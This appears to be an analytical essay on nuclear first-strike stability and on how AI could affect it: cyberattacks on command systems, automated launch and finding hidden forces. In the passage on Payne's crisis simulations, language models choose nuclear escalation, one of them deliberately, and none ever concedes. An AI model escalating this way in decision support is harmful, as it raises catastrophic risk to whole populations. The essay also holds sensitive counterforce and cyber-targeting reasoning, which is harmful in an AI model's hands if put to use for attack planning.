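### First-strike advantage and bargaining

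James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason he gave for why they sometimes fail to reach it is that each may be unable to trust the other to keep it. An advantage to striking first can create this problem.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in total, and A's peaceful share is *x*. A would win a war with probability *p*₁ if it attacked first and *p*₂ if B did. War costs them *a* and *b*. A will keep the peace only if *x* is at least *p*₁ − *a*, and B only if *x* is at most *p*₂ + *b*. A share that satisfies both exists only if

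p₁ − p₂ ≤ a + b.

Peace requires that the advantage of going first be no greater than the combined costs of war. Take two evenly matched states, A and B, each of which wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if it is attacked. If war costs each of them 0.15 of the value of what they are disputing, A will fight unless it gets at least 0.55, and B will not leave it more than 0.45, so no settlement lasts. If war costs each of them 0.25, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. At that same cost but without the first-strike advantage, any share between 0.25 and 0.75 would hold. Fearon pointed out that a narrower range also makes the two sides more likely to miss it by misjudging each other's strength.

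Fearon's condition, like the threshold, doesn't include a term for whether the two sides are equal. It also assumes that the states know their chances of winning and that war brings the same losses whoever starts it. The second assumption fits conventional wars better than nuclear ones, where the main purpose of striking first is to reduce the attacker's own losses. If both sides are sure of devastating retaliation, each would lose more than it could win, so a settlement always exists. An attacker that could disarm its rival might lose almost nothing, and then even a modest advantage from striking first would rule out a lasting settlement.

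### Scoring whole arsenals

To compare actual forces, RAND analysts Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) set the cost of striking first against the cost of waiting and being struck in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. Kent and Thaler developed the method the following year in *First-Strike Stability*, which defines stability, roughly, as neither superpower thinking that the state of the forces gives the other a reason to strike first in a crisis. For each side, they divided the cost of going first by the cost of going second, then multiplied the two ratios. A result of 1 means that neither side would lower its cost by going first, and a result near 0 means that at least one side would lower its cost a great deal.

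With the invented numbers above, being struck has a net cost of 100. Going first has a net cost of 70 if 80 per cent of the rival's force would survive, and 10 if 20 per cent would. The index is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in the safer case and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the more dangerous one. The university handout's measure, which multiplies differences in striking power, falls to zero when only one side is vulnerable. The RAND index would still be low, indicating danger, because the safe side could greatly reduce its net cost by attacking the vulnerable one.

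Neither measure includes *q*, the probability leaders assign to an attack. The index describes only how much the forces would reward a first strike in a crisis. That makes it useful for planning, since governments can choose their weapons years ahead but cannot predict a rival's state of mind.

Kent, DeValk and Thaler found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988. They also found that cutting the number of weapons alone would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the type and basing of weapons mattered more. They recommended combining cuts with safer basing.

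Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the method to nationwide missile defences and concluded that these would generally erode stability. In the illustration, a defence that stops half the retaliation is much more dangerous when B's forces are already exposed. It lowers A's threshold from 0.64 to 0.43 if 80 per cent of B's force would survive, but from 0.20 to zero if only 20 per cent would.

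### What the arithmetic leaves out

Ellsberg warned that deterrence could fail even when his condition showed that waiting was better, because the estimates might be wrong, the payoffs might change, or somebody might act without calculating.

If A thinks 5 per cent of B's force would survive, then according to the formula, A should strike, even if 80 per cent would actually survive and A would suffer eight times what it hoped to gain. B could try to correct the mistake by showing A how B's forces would survive, but that might help A destroy them. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, particularly with cyber capabilities, which may stop working once a rival learns of them.

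Doubt about its own weapons makes a state less likely to strike first. No state has ever fired hundreds of missiles at another's silos, and an attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation. Suppose A's plan would leave B with 5 per cent of its force if it worked, but A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will fail completely. The expected survivability is then 14.5 per cent, and the threshold rises from zero to 0.10. With a 30 per cent chance of failure, the threshold is 0.37. A tool that made planners more confident without making their weapons better would remove some of this restraint.

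Many leaders would also find a surprise attack morally repugnant. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy compared a proposed air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor. If attacking a rival that would have stayed at peace carries a moral penalty of 30, the threshold at 5 per cent survivability rises from 0 to 0.38. This restraint is hard to rely on, because a leader convinced that the enemy is about to attack may no longer think of the strike as a surprise attack.

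The payoffs can also change during a crisis. The calculation gives continued peace a value of zero, but Ellsberg noted that this value could fall after a defeat in a limited war, an uprising or the loss of an ally. If it falls to −10, the threshold at 20 per cent survivability drops from 0.20 to zero, while the threshold at 80 per cent drops only from 0.64 to 0.60. Leaders with secure forces can therefore become desperate and still have reason not to attack. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that leaders might strike out of desperation and fatalism even without calculating that an attack would benefit them.

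Historically, most governments seem to have been slower to pre-empt than the advantage of striking first would imply. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen, and counted only three among the wars between states since 1816. But few of those governments faced a rival that could have disarmed them within an hour.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

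No government has let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers to test how they would handle a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

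In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne also gave nuclear-level moves a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. Only the side that made the move knew when this had happened by accident.

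Payne wrote one of the seven scenarios, "First Strike Fear", to test pre-emption. He told both models that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and might launch within hours, that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the terms used above, he gave them a high *q* and a survivability close to zero.

The three models responded differently. Gemini, playing GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn and wrote that it was running out of time to strike first. GPT-5.2 chose only a final warning against Gemini in this scenario, but an accident escalated it to all-out war. Claude, playing Gemini, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It wrote that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it might set off the war it was trying to prevent. By the fourth turn it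 had also written that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack. Claude later escalated and won.

Gemini's choice matches the formula's result for the payoffs Payne described, so it is weak evidence that the model reasoned badly. Claude's caution is more interesting because, with those payoffs, striking would have been right even if the intelligence was false. Claude seems to have doubted the whole briefing, as a sensible human leader might.

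In Payne's games, the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game at once. If only one side launched an all-out strike, it could therefore win before the other had a chance to retaliate. Payne described one state's forces as highly survivable and the other's as moderately survivable, but the scoring did not penalize an attacker for the forces that survived its strike. The games therefore show little about how the models would behave against a rival that was certain to hit back.

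The games are more informative about backing down. Conceding stabilises Powell's crises, and the models could do it on every turn, but across all 21 games none chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Their mildest move was to return to the starting positions, which they did in 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models reluctant to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His scenarios may have contributed, since several included warnings that backing down would bring defections or defeat.

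GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of the open-ended games and lost to both rivals every time. When a scenario had a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. This resembles Ellsberg's point about the falling value of peace, because a side that is behind on the last turn gains nothing by waiting. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

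The games between copies of the same model come closest to a test of equal AI capability. Two copies of Claude went nuclear by the fourth turn, and their game ended in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The games used different scenarios, and the two states had different arsenals, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the models alone. Still, having the same model on both sides did not reliably produce restraint.

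Payne acknowledges that the experiment was small, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested. The experiment had no human players for comparison. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks came from the accident rule, so the experiment's only evidence that models will deliberately choose one is a single move by Gemini, in the scenario where Payne had told it that striking first was the way to survive.

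## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks stop a nuclear state from retaliating?

A missile that survives a first strike is no use if the order to fire never reaches it. A rival might therefore attack a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) instead of its weapons. Much of NC3 runs on computers, and AI models are getting better at finding flaws in software. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyber operations were the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, though he stressed how uncertain any judgement about them must be.

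### What the command system does

To retaliate, a state must detect the attack with its satellites and radars, inform its leaders, wait for them to decide, send their order to the crews, and launch weapons that reach their targets. American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 150 separate systems by Nikita Lalwani's count, and more than 250 by an estimate that the Modern War Institute at West Point cites.

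The harm from a cyberattack would depend on the stage it hit. Disabling the warning system might let a nuclear attack arrive undetected, and corrupting its data might make it show an attack that isn't happening. Leaders who lost touch with their commanders might decide too late or not at all. Interfering with the transmission of orders lowers *c*, the share of surviving crews that receive a valid order. A fault in the weapons could keep them from working even after the order arrived.

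American officials have worried about their ability to retaliate for decades. In 1979 a task group at Strategic Air Command called its warning and communications systems "fragile". Two years later a Pentagon report concluded that the United States could not be sure of keeping its leaders connected to its nuclear forces. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, *Journal of Cybersecurity*, 2017) adds that government auditors still found gaps in 2015.

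Gartzke and Lindsay also describe CANOPY WING, an American programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices. They infer that its planners meant to attack Soviet weapons at the same time, because a blinded opponent would eventually recover and would by then expect the worst.

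### Why it is hard to cut off a nuclear force

To prevent retaliation completely, an attacker has to block every channel for launch orders at about the same time. Suppose a state has five independent channels and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If all five ran on the same software, a single flaw might let the attacker block them all, and the chance could be as high as 80 per cent. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore recommend varied equipment as well as spare channels. They mention reports that Russia still used punch cards in parts of its system. Many modern hacking tools would not work on such old equipment, although it may also lack defences against modern methods.

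States also try to isolate their most important networks. Lindsay (2019) judges in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that most nuclear states have some ability to attack a rival's NC3, but that gaining remote access would be very difficult.

Some forces can retaliate even when cut off from their government. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may or may not order retaliation. Jamming a submarine's communications would therefore not reliably prevent it from firing, and might help convince its commander that the country had been destroyed.

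Winter-Levy adds that states defend these networks better than almost any others, and will use AI to defend them too. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, because it can't know when a crisis will come, and a defender that found the intrusion might treat it as the start of an attack. The attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, since a test might look like the beginning of a war. It has to test on a model of the network, which can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system.

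The payoffs from the previous section show how much this doubt matters. Suppose 80 per cent of B's force would survive a strike by A, but A has planted malware designed to cut off three-quarters of the surviving crews. If the malware worked, only 20 per cent of B's force could fire. If A were certain it would work, A's threshold for striking first would fall from 0.64 to 0.20. If A gave it an even chance of working, A would expect half of B's force to fire, and the threshold would be 0.50.

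AI would help an attacker with some of these obstacles more than others. Varied equipment protects a state mainly because the attacker must find a different flaw in each system, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that AI makes finding flaws easier. But anyone can download Firefox and practise on it thousands of times. An attacker can't do that with the Russian launch network, and a better model doesn't by itself provide a copy of the network or a way into it.

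### Delay and confusion

A cyberattack that only delayed retaliation might still help the attacker. Winter-Levy suggests that a delay could give the attacker time to find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. Holding up the launch order for an hour could be as good as destroying the missiles if they are in silos that warheads will hit in 20 minutes, but it would only postpone retaliation from a submarine that the attacker cannot find.

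Jacquelyn Schneider, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, is more worried about false data than about missing data. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), she points out that modern warning systems draw on so many sensors that disabling one hardly matters, but far fewer centres combine the sensors' data. If operators there found that someone had altered a little of the data, and did not understand the algorithms that processed it, they might stop trusting any of it.

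Schneider thinks a network's design affects which kind of nuclear war it makes more likely. A few large centres that serve only nuclear forces invite deliberate attack, because the attacker can be fairly sure what it will achieve. If those centres also serve conventional forces, a rival fighting a conventional war may attack them without meaning to threaten the nuclear deterrent. Many small centres reserved for nuclear forces are the safest, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

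Losing trust in a warning system could make leaders slower or quicker to act. In the previous section's example, an alarm raised a leader's estimate that an attack was under way from 1 per cent to 31. If the leader thought there was an even chance that an intruder had blinded the system, and so expected it to catch only 45 per cent of attacks, the same alarm would raise the estimate to only 19 per cent. But an unexplained sensor failure could be a sign of attack. If half of all attacks began with such a failure, and one also happened on 1 per cent of days without an attack, a failure would raise the estimate from 1 per cent to 34.

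*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes war games with 580 players, which provide the best evidence on how people react. Players who feared that their own command systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Players who were overconfident in their ability to hack the other side posed a greater danger, because they attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear of vulnerability had a slower effect, encouraging players to automate launches or authorise subordinates to launch. Players in a game don't risk their own cities, so their restraint is weaker evidence than their temptation to attack, automate or delegate, which leaders in a real crisis would presumably share.

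### A weapon that has to stay secret

A state can usually display its nuclear weapons without making them much less useful. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square, and a rival that learned a good deal about them still could not stop them all. But a cyber capability against NC3 may become useless once the target learns of it, because the target can then repair the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber capabilities are much better for winning a war than for deterring one.

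If state A has secretly disabled much of state B's command system, this creates a danger in a crisis because A knows that B's deterrent is broken, but B does not, and A cannot risk telling B.

Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 1, and each would have an even chance of winning a war. B thinks its retaliation would do 0.6 of damage to A. War would then be worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 to A, so B expects A to accept almost any offer and proposes 0.2. But because of its malware, A expects only 0.1 of damage, which makes war worth 0.4, so it refuses. B might have been willing to offer 0.4 if it had known how vulnerable it was. However, if A revealed the malware to get a better offer, B would remove it, and war would again be worth −0.1 to A.

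B is wrong about *c*, though it may know exactly how many warheads it has and how many would survive. If 40 would survive and B expects 90 per cent of their crews to receive the order, it counts on launching 36. If only 10 per cent do, it will launch 4. B then takes risks that would be reasonable with 36 warheads but are reckless with 4, and its allies may do the same.

Gartzke and Lindsay's expectations for a crisis depend on whether one side has penetrated the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and on what the target notices.

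| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Stable deterrence | War |
| Target detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | Bluff, or use-or-lose pressure | Coercion, or use-or-lose pressure |
| Target detects an intrusion and repairs it | Spiral of hostility | Spiral of hostility |

An undetected intrusion is the most dangerous case because only one side knows the true balance. If the target finds the intrusion but cannot remove it, it may back down, or it may fire while some of its weapons still work. Even a successful repair does harm, because the target now knows what its rival was preparing. The target may also believe in an intrusion that never happened, perhaps because its rival wanted it to.

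The main weakness of the argument is that states had secret advantages over their rivals' forces before computers existed. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines far more closely than Moscow knew, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. However, the United States never had a secret advantage that it expected to prevent all Soviet retaliation. Gartzke and Lindsay think attacks on nuclear command, control and communications only slightly increase a tiny risk of nuclear war, but that any increase matters when the stakes are so high.

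### When spying looks like an attack

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that if a state enters a rival's command network only to spy, the rival could mistake this for preparation to disable the network. Gartzke and Lindsay note that reconnaissance uses many of the same methods as sabotage, so a defender that finds an intruder may not be able to tell which is under way. Acton added that malware meant for conventional forces could accidentally spread to nuclear ones, and that a state could blame its rival for a third party's intrusion.

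Acton made a related argument in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war between the United States and China, each side would have good reason to attack these shared systems to stop the other from directing its ships and aircraft. The victim would also lose part of its nuclear command system, and might conclude that a first strike was coming.

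A government that believes an intruder could disable its missiles faces pressure to launch them before it loses them, even if the intruder could not. It might still hold back, as most of the war-game players did, and a state with submarines at sea has less reason to hurry.

### Distrust and automation

A government that fears losing control of its weapons may hand some of that control to a machine. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A state that expects to lose its leaders within minutes has the most to gain from a system that detects attacks or launches missiles faster than people can, so it may accept one that is not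 very reliable.

Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States to automate their nuclear forces. In 2016, the general in charge of the U.S. Air Force's nuclear bombers said he wanted a "man in the loop" aboard the new B-21. Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker, and it has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle.

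Automating early warning is risky because no one has data on real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a model on simulated ones, and it might fail when a real situation looked different. People also tend to trust machines too much. Horowitz cites experiments in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

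He expects this overconfidence to be worst when a technology is new. Accidents may then make users trust it too little, and with experience their trust may eventually match its performance. This sequence is plausible but speculative, since nuclear states might never let a system fail often enough to learn from it.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence to test any of this, and that militaries have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons. In the war games, vulnerability encouraged players to automate, which supports his argument. Britain is harder to explain, because it relies on a few submarines but plans for the possible loss of its government by leaving a letter for a human commander to read. Distrust of the command system can explain why a government gives up some control, but not whether it gives that control to a machine or an officer. Horowitz's other explanation,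 that autocrats who fear coups have reason to trust machines more than their own soldiers, may help explain that choice.

### Perimeter and launch on warning

The Soviet Union built its own backup launch system, called Perimeter or the "Dead Hand", when its leaders feared that new American missiles in Europe could kill them with only minutes' warning. Horowitz says that accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it gave local commanders the authority to launch and fired rockets that broadcast the launch order. That would make it semi-automatic, since people would still carry out the launch. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still maintains it.

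There is a reasonable case that a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which was meant to ensure retaliation even if the country's leaders were killed, makes war less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, said that it let leaders wait. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so rivals that didn't know about it could not take it into account. And if a fault or an intruder convinced such a system that an attack had taken place, the only safeguard left would be a few officers in a bunker, with no contact with anyone who could correct the error.

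Launch on warning is another response to the same fear. A state fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads land, so retaliation doesn't depend on its missiles or leaders surviving. The United States and Russia both keep this option, and the Pentagon believes China is developing it. Because a missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, a president might have only a few minutes to decide.

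Launching on warning makes a state less dependent on communications that must work after an attack, but more dependent on warning data, which an intruder might corrupt. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Horowitz fears that governments confident in AI might remove the officer in Petrov's position, or that the officer might defer to the machine. He also sees a possible benefit, because a model that recognised a real launch sooner would give leaders more time to check it.

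### Promises of human control

Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain, France and the United States made a joint commitment to human control the same year, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's position is more ambiguous, according to the Modern War Institute. North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately".

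None of these promises is a treaty or provides for inspection. The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international expert body, proposed legally binding limits in 2025. Some American analysts instead want the United States to build an AI-enabled "dead hand". The head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that his forces would use AI to speed up human decisions.

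Herbert Lin of Stanford has also observed that the wording often leaves unclear whether human control extends to assessing early-warning data or recommending targets. A president would still be in the loop with only six minutes to approve a plan that one AI system chose in response to an attack that another reported. The American wording is stricter than most because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the decision. But rivals can't check whether a person examined that information.

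### What equality would change

Gartzke and Lindsay think crises are safest between two strong, well-defended states and most dangerous between a strong state and a weak one. They rank evenly matched states with weaker defences, such as India and Pakistan, as slightly less stable than the strong pairs. Based on this ranking, giving every state the same AI would help if it helped states repair their command systems more than it helped rivals attack them.

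How the two sides came to have equally capable AI affects how well a defender can protect its command network. If the network has 20 serious flaws and both sides have the identical model, which always finds the same ten, the defender can repair every flaw the attacker would find. Equally capable models from rival laboratories may find different flaws. If the attacker's model has an even chance of finding each of the ten flaws the defender missed, the attacker will have about five to use. If the attacker has enough computing power for three independent searches, it will have nearly nine.

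The defender has an advantage because it can inspect its own software, while the attacker may have to guess what the network looks like. But the defender has to fix flaws without breaking a system that must work at any moment, so some known ones may remain for months.

A defender could try to estimate how many flaws it has missed by searching twice. If each search found ten flaws and five appeared in both, each search probably finds about half of them, which implies 20 in all and five still hidden. But two copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws. If nine of the ten appeared in both searches, the defender would conclude that it had found nearly everything, even if there were 20 and nine remained hidden. Using a different model for the second search would give a better estimate, though the rival may have a model that the defender cannot obtain.

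Even if both sides had equally capable AI, neither would know what weaknesses the other had found. Both could hold malware that would cut off three-quarters of the other's surviving crews. In the earlier example, each side would then be ready to strike if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 20 per cent, but would believe that its rival's threshold was 64 per cent. Each might therefore think it safe to mobilise its forces in a way that the other read as a 40 per cent chance of attack, although that would be enough to make the other ready to strike.

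### Could rivals agree to leave command systems alone?

A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command, control and communications would suit any two states that fear each other's first strike. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that it would last, because nobody could monitor a weapon that works by deception. They also think the United States would have strong reasons to keep preparing such attacks in case deterrence failed. The incentive to cheat is greatest when one side expects to disarm the other and smallest when both have forces that could retaliate without orders, so a ban would be easiest to agree on when it was least needed. Equally capable AI might help, since both sides would be giving up roughly the same capability.

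In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The arrangement requires no inspection and gives a government that detects an intrusion an alternative to preparing for war. It works less well if the government being notified is responsible for the intrusion and will deny it.

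Acton recommended that states limit their own operations against such systems and develop shared norms. Entanglement makes it hard to define what the norms would cover. If a state listed only its purely nuclear systems, it would leave the shared ones exposed and might give an attacker a useful list. If it included the shared ones, it would be asking its rival not to interfere with satellites that guide ships and aircraft in a conventional war, a restriction few military commanders would accept.

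A norm against planting spyware in command networks could also make violations more frightening. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack, and a 90 per cent chance that a rival planning an attack would have planted spyware in the government's command network. If rivals with no such plan did so 60 per cent of the time, finding spyware would raise the estimated chance of attack to only 1.5 per cent. If the norm reduced that 60 per cent to 5 per cent, the same discovery would raise the estimate to 15 per cent. The reduction in intrusions would probably justify this added alarm, but the two governments would need a quick way to explain the remaining ones.

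The Modern War Institute also suggests that states might declare some tampering with AI inside nuclear systems off limits, because corrupted data could make the AI behave unpredictably. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, based on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. He also favours a shared commitment to human control of nuclear launches, but warns that the states least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack would be the least willing to sign it.

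States can take some protective steps without an agreement. Gartzke and Lindsay want presidents and defence secretaries to understand and approve any operation against a rival's NC3, including spying. They also want states to show rivals that their own forces would still work on a damaged network. A state could, for example, hold an exercise with its main networks switched off and let foreign observers see that the orders got through, without revealing which channel carried the orders.

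## Could AI find and destroy hidden nuclear forces?

To retaliate, a state needs surviving missiles as well as secure communications. Submarines at sea and, in Russia and China, road-mobile missile launchers are the forces most likely to survive a first strike. Attackers struggle to find them, but AI might help because it is good at detecting faint patterns in large amounts of data.

Govind Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a nuclear rival. By his account it would have to do six things together:

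1. stop the rival from launching on warning;
2. find and destroy its submarines;
3. find and destroy its mobile launchers;
4. destroy its silos;
5. intercept any missiles that survive;
6. overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

He thinks cost has stood in the way of this, not physics, and that AI could remove much of the cost.

### Tracking submarines

A submarine's machinery makes a little noise, its steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and in some conditions its wake leaves a pattern on the surface that radar satellites might detect. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible use of AI would be to combine these signals, since no single sensor is reliable enough.

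Suppose ten submarines are hiding in an ocean that the searcher divides into 300,000 patches. A sensor that detects a submarine 95 per cent of the time and falsely detects one in 0.1 per cent of empty patches would report nine or ten real contacts and about 300 false ones. If the searcher counted only contacts that a second, equally good sensor of another kind confirmed, almost all the false ones would disappear, but both sensors would detect each submarine only 90 per cent of the time. Better software would weigh the two signals together instead of requiring both, which would reduce the number of missed submarines but not eliminate it. A defender could also try to fool both sensors, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

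Pimpale proposes using large constellations of satellites to find submarines. Some would carry radar, which the United States has begun to develop, and others would measure depth with lasers. He says the lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather, though a submarine could evade them by diving deeper or staying under cloud. Because satellites would catch only glimpses of submarines, he would use underwater drones to follow them. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own navies could use similar drones to protect them.

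Researchers who have studied the problem are mostly doubtful. Stefanick (2025) expects protective measures to improve faster than detection methods, and missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found a real improvement only from using AI to process sonar data, and judged it incremental. His finding counts directly against Pimpale's plan, which depends on satellites.

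Neither forecast would hold for as long if science sped up. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone to sea, the field would have made a century's progress. At that rate, Stefanick's 20 years would shrink to two. One possible route they mention is the discovery of superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. No one has confirmed such a discovery, and faster science would also help those trying to hide submarines.

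### Chasing launchers

In a crisis, mobile launchers leave their garrisons and move between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting, often at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can take images in darkness and through cloud. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software trained on pictures of launchers could search this material much faster.

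The attacker doesn't need an exact position. It can cover the area that a launcher might have reached with nuclear explosions, and this area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. If the last sighting was 30 minutes before the warheads arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, and the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover the circle. If the sighting was 10 minutes old, it needs about 11. For 50 launchers, that is the difference between 5,000 warheads and about 550. (Gaps between the explosions would raise both figures, and a launcher confined to a few roads would lower them.)

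The same geometry helps the defender, because a launcher that drives twice as fast can reach four times the area. Winter-Levy mentions faster driving as one of several simple countermeasures, though it makes accidents more likely. Nikita Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on other countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting or building decoy vehicles. In a crisis, a state might also attack the satellites, but its rival could see this as the start of a war.

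Very accurate, low-yield warheads would work against silos, whose positions are known, but an attacker would need many large warheads to destroy a launcher that could be anywhere in a few hundred square kilometres. This is a problem for another part of Pimpale's plan, in which he expects low-yield warheads to reduce the deaths from a disarming attack from millions to tens of thousands, making it easier for leaders to order one.

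### The arithmetic of finding everything

An attacker that finds nearly every weapon can still face terrible retaliation. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten hidden targets, its chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the chance for each target is 99 per cent, the chance of finding all ten is about 90 per cent.

| Chance of finding each target | All of 3 | All of 10 | All of 50 | All of 100 |
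|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The attacker also has to destroy what it finds. If its chance of destroying each target it finds is also 95 per cent, its chance of eliminating all ten falls from 60 per cent to 36 per cent.

The number of hidden targets depends on when the attack comes. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons and most submarines are in port, so the attacker may have only a handful of submarines to find. He adds that missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, before its leaders had assessed the warning and ordered a launch.

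A state could protect itself by keeping more submarines at sea. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding them all would fall from 86 per cent with three on patrol to 74 per cent with six. Sending the extra submarines out only in a crisis is riskier, since the rival might see this as preparation for war and have a reason to strike before they leave.

These figures assume that the attacker's success against one target is independent of its success against the others. Suppose instead that all ten submarines have the same pump, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the attacker's software can recognise its sound. The software then finds either all ten or none. Each submarine is as likely to escape as before, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 60 per cent to 95. A shared weakness therefore helps the attacker, although a failed attack would leave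 ten submarines able to retaliate instead of one or two.

An attacker's weapons can share weaknesses too. Firing a second weapon at each target would make up for most misses, but not if both weapons relied on the same mistaken position.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together. He does not see how even a very advanced AI could estimate the attack's chance of success. Suppose the software's estimate is a 99 per cent chance of finding each of ten targets, but its users think there is a one-in-five chance that the rival's decoys reduce this to 50 per cent for each target. Allowing for the decoys lowers the chance of finding all ten from 90 per cent to 72 per cent.

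An attacker may not need to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute between strategists who think destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is pointless, because the rest would still be devastating, and those who see a vast difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The difference matters most to a government that expects an attack within hours, because striking first may mean losing two cities instead of 20.

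### Intercepting the survivors

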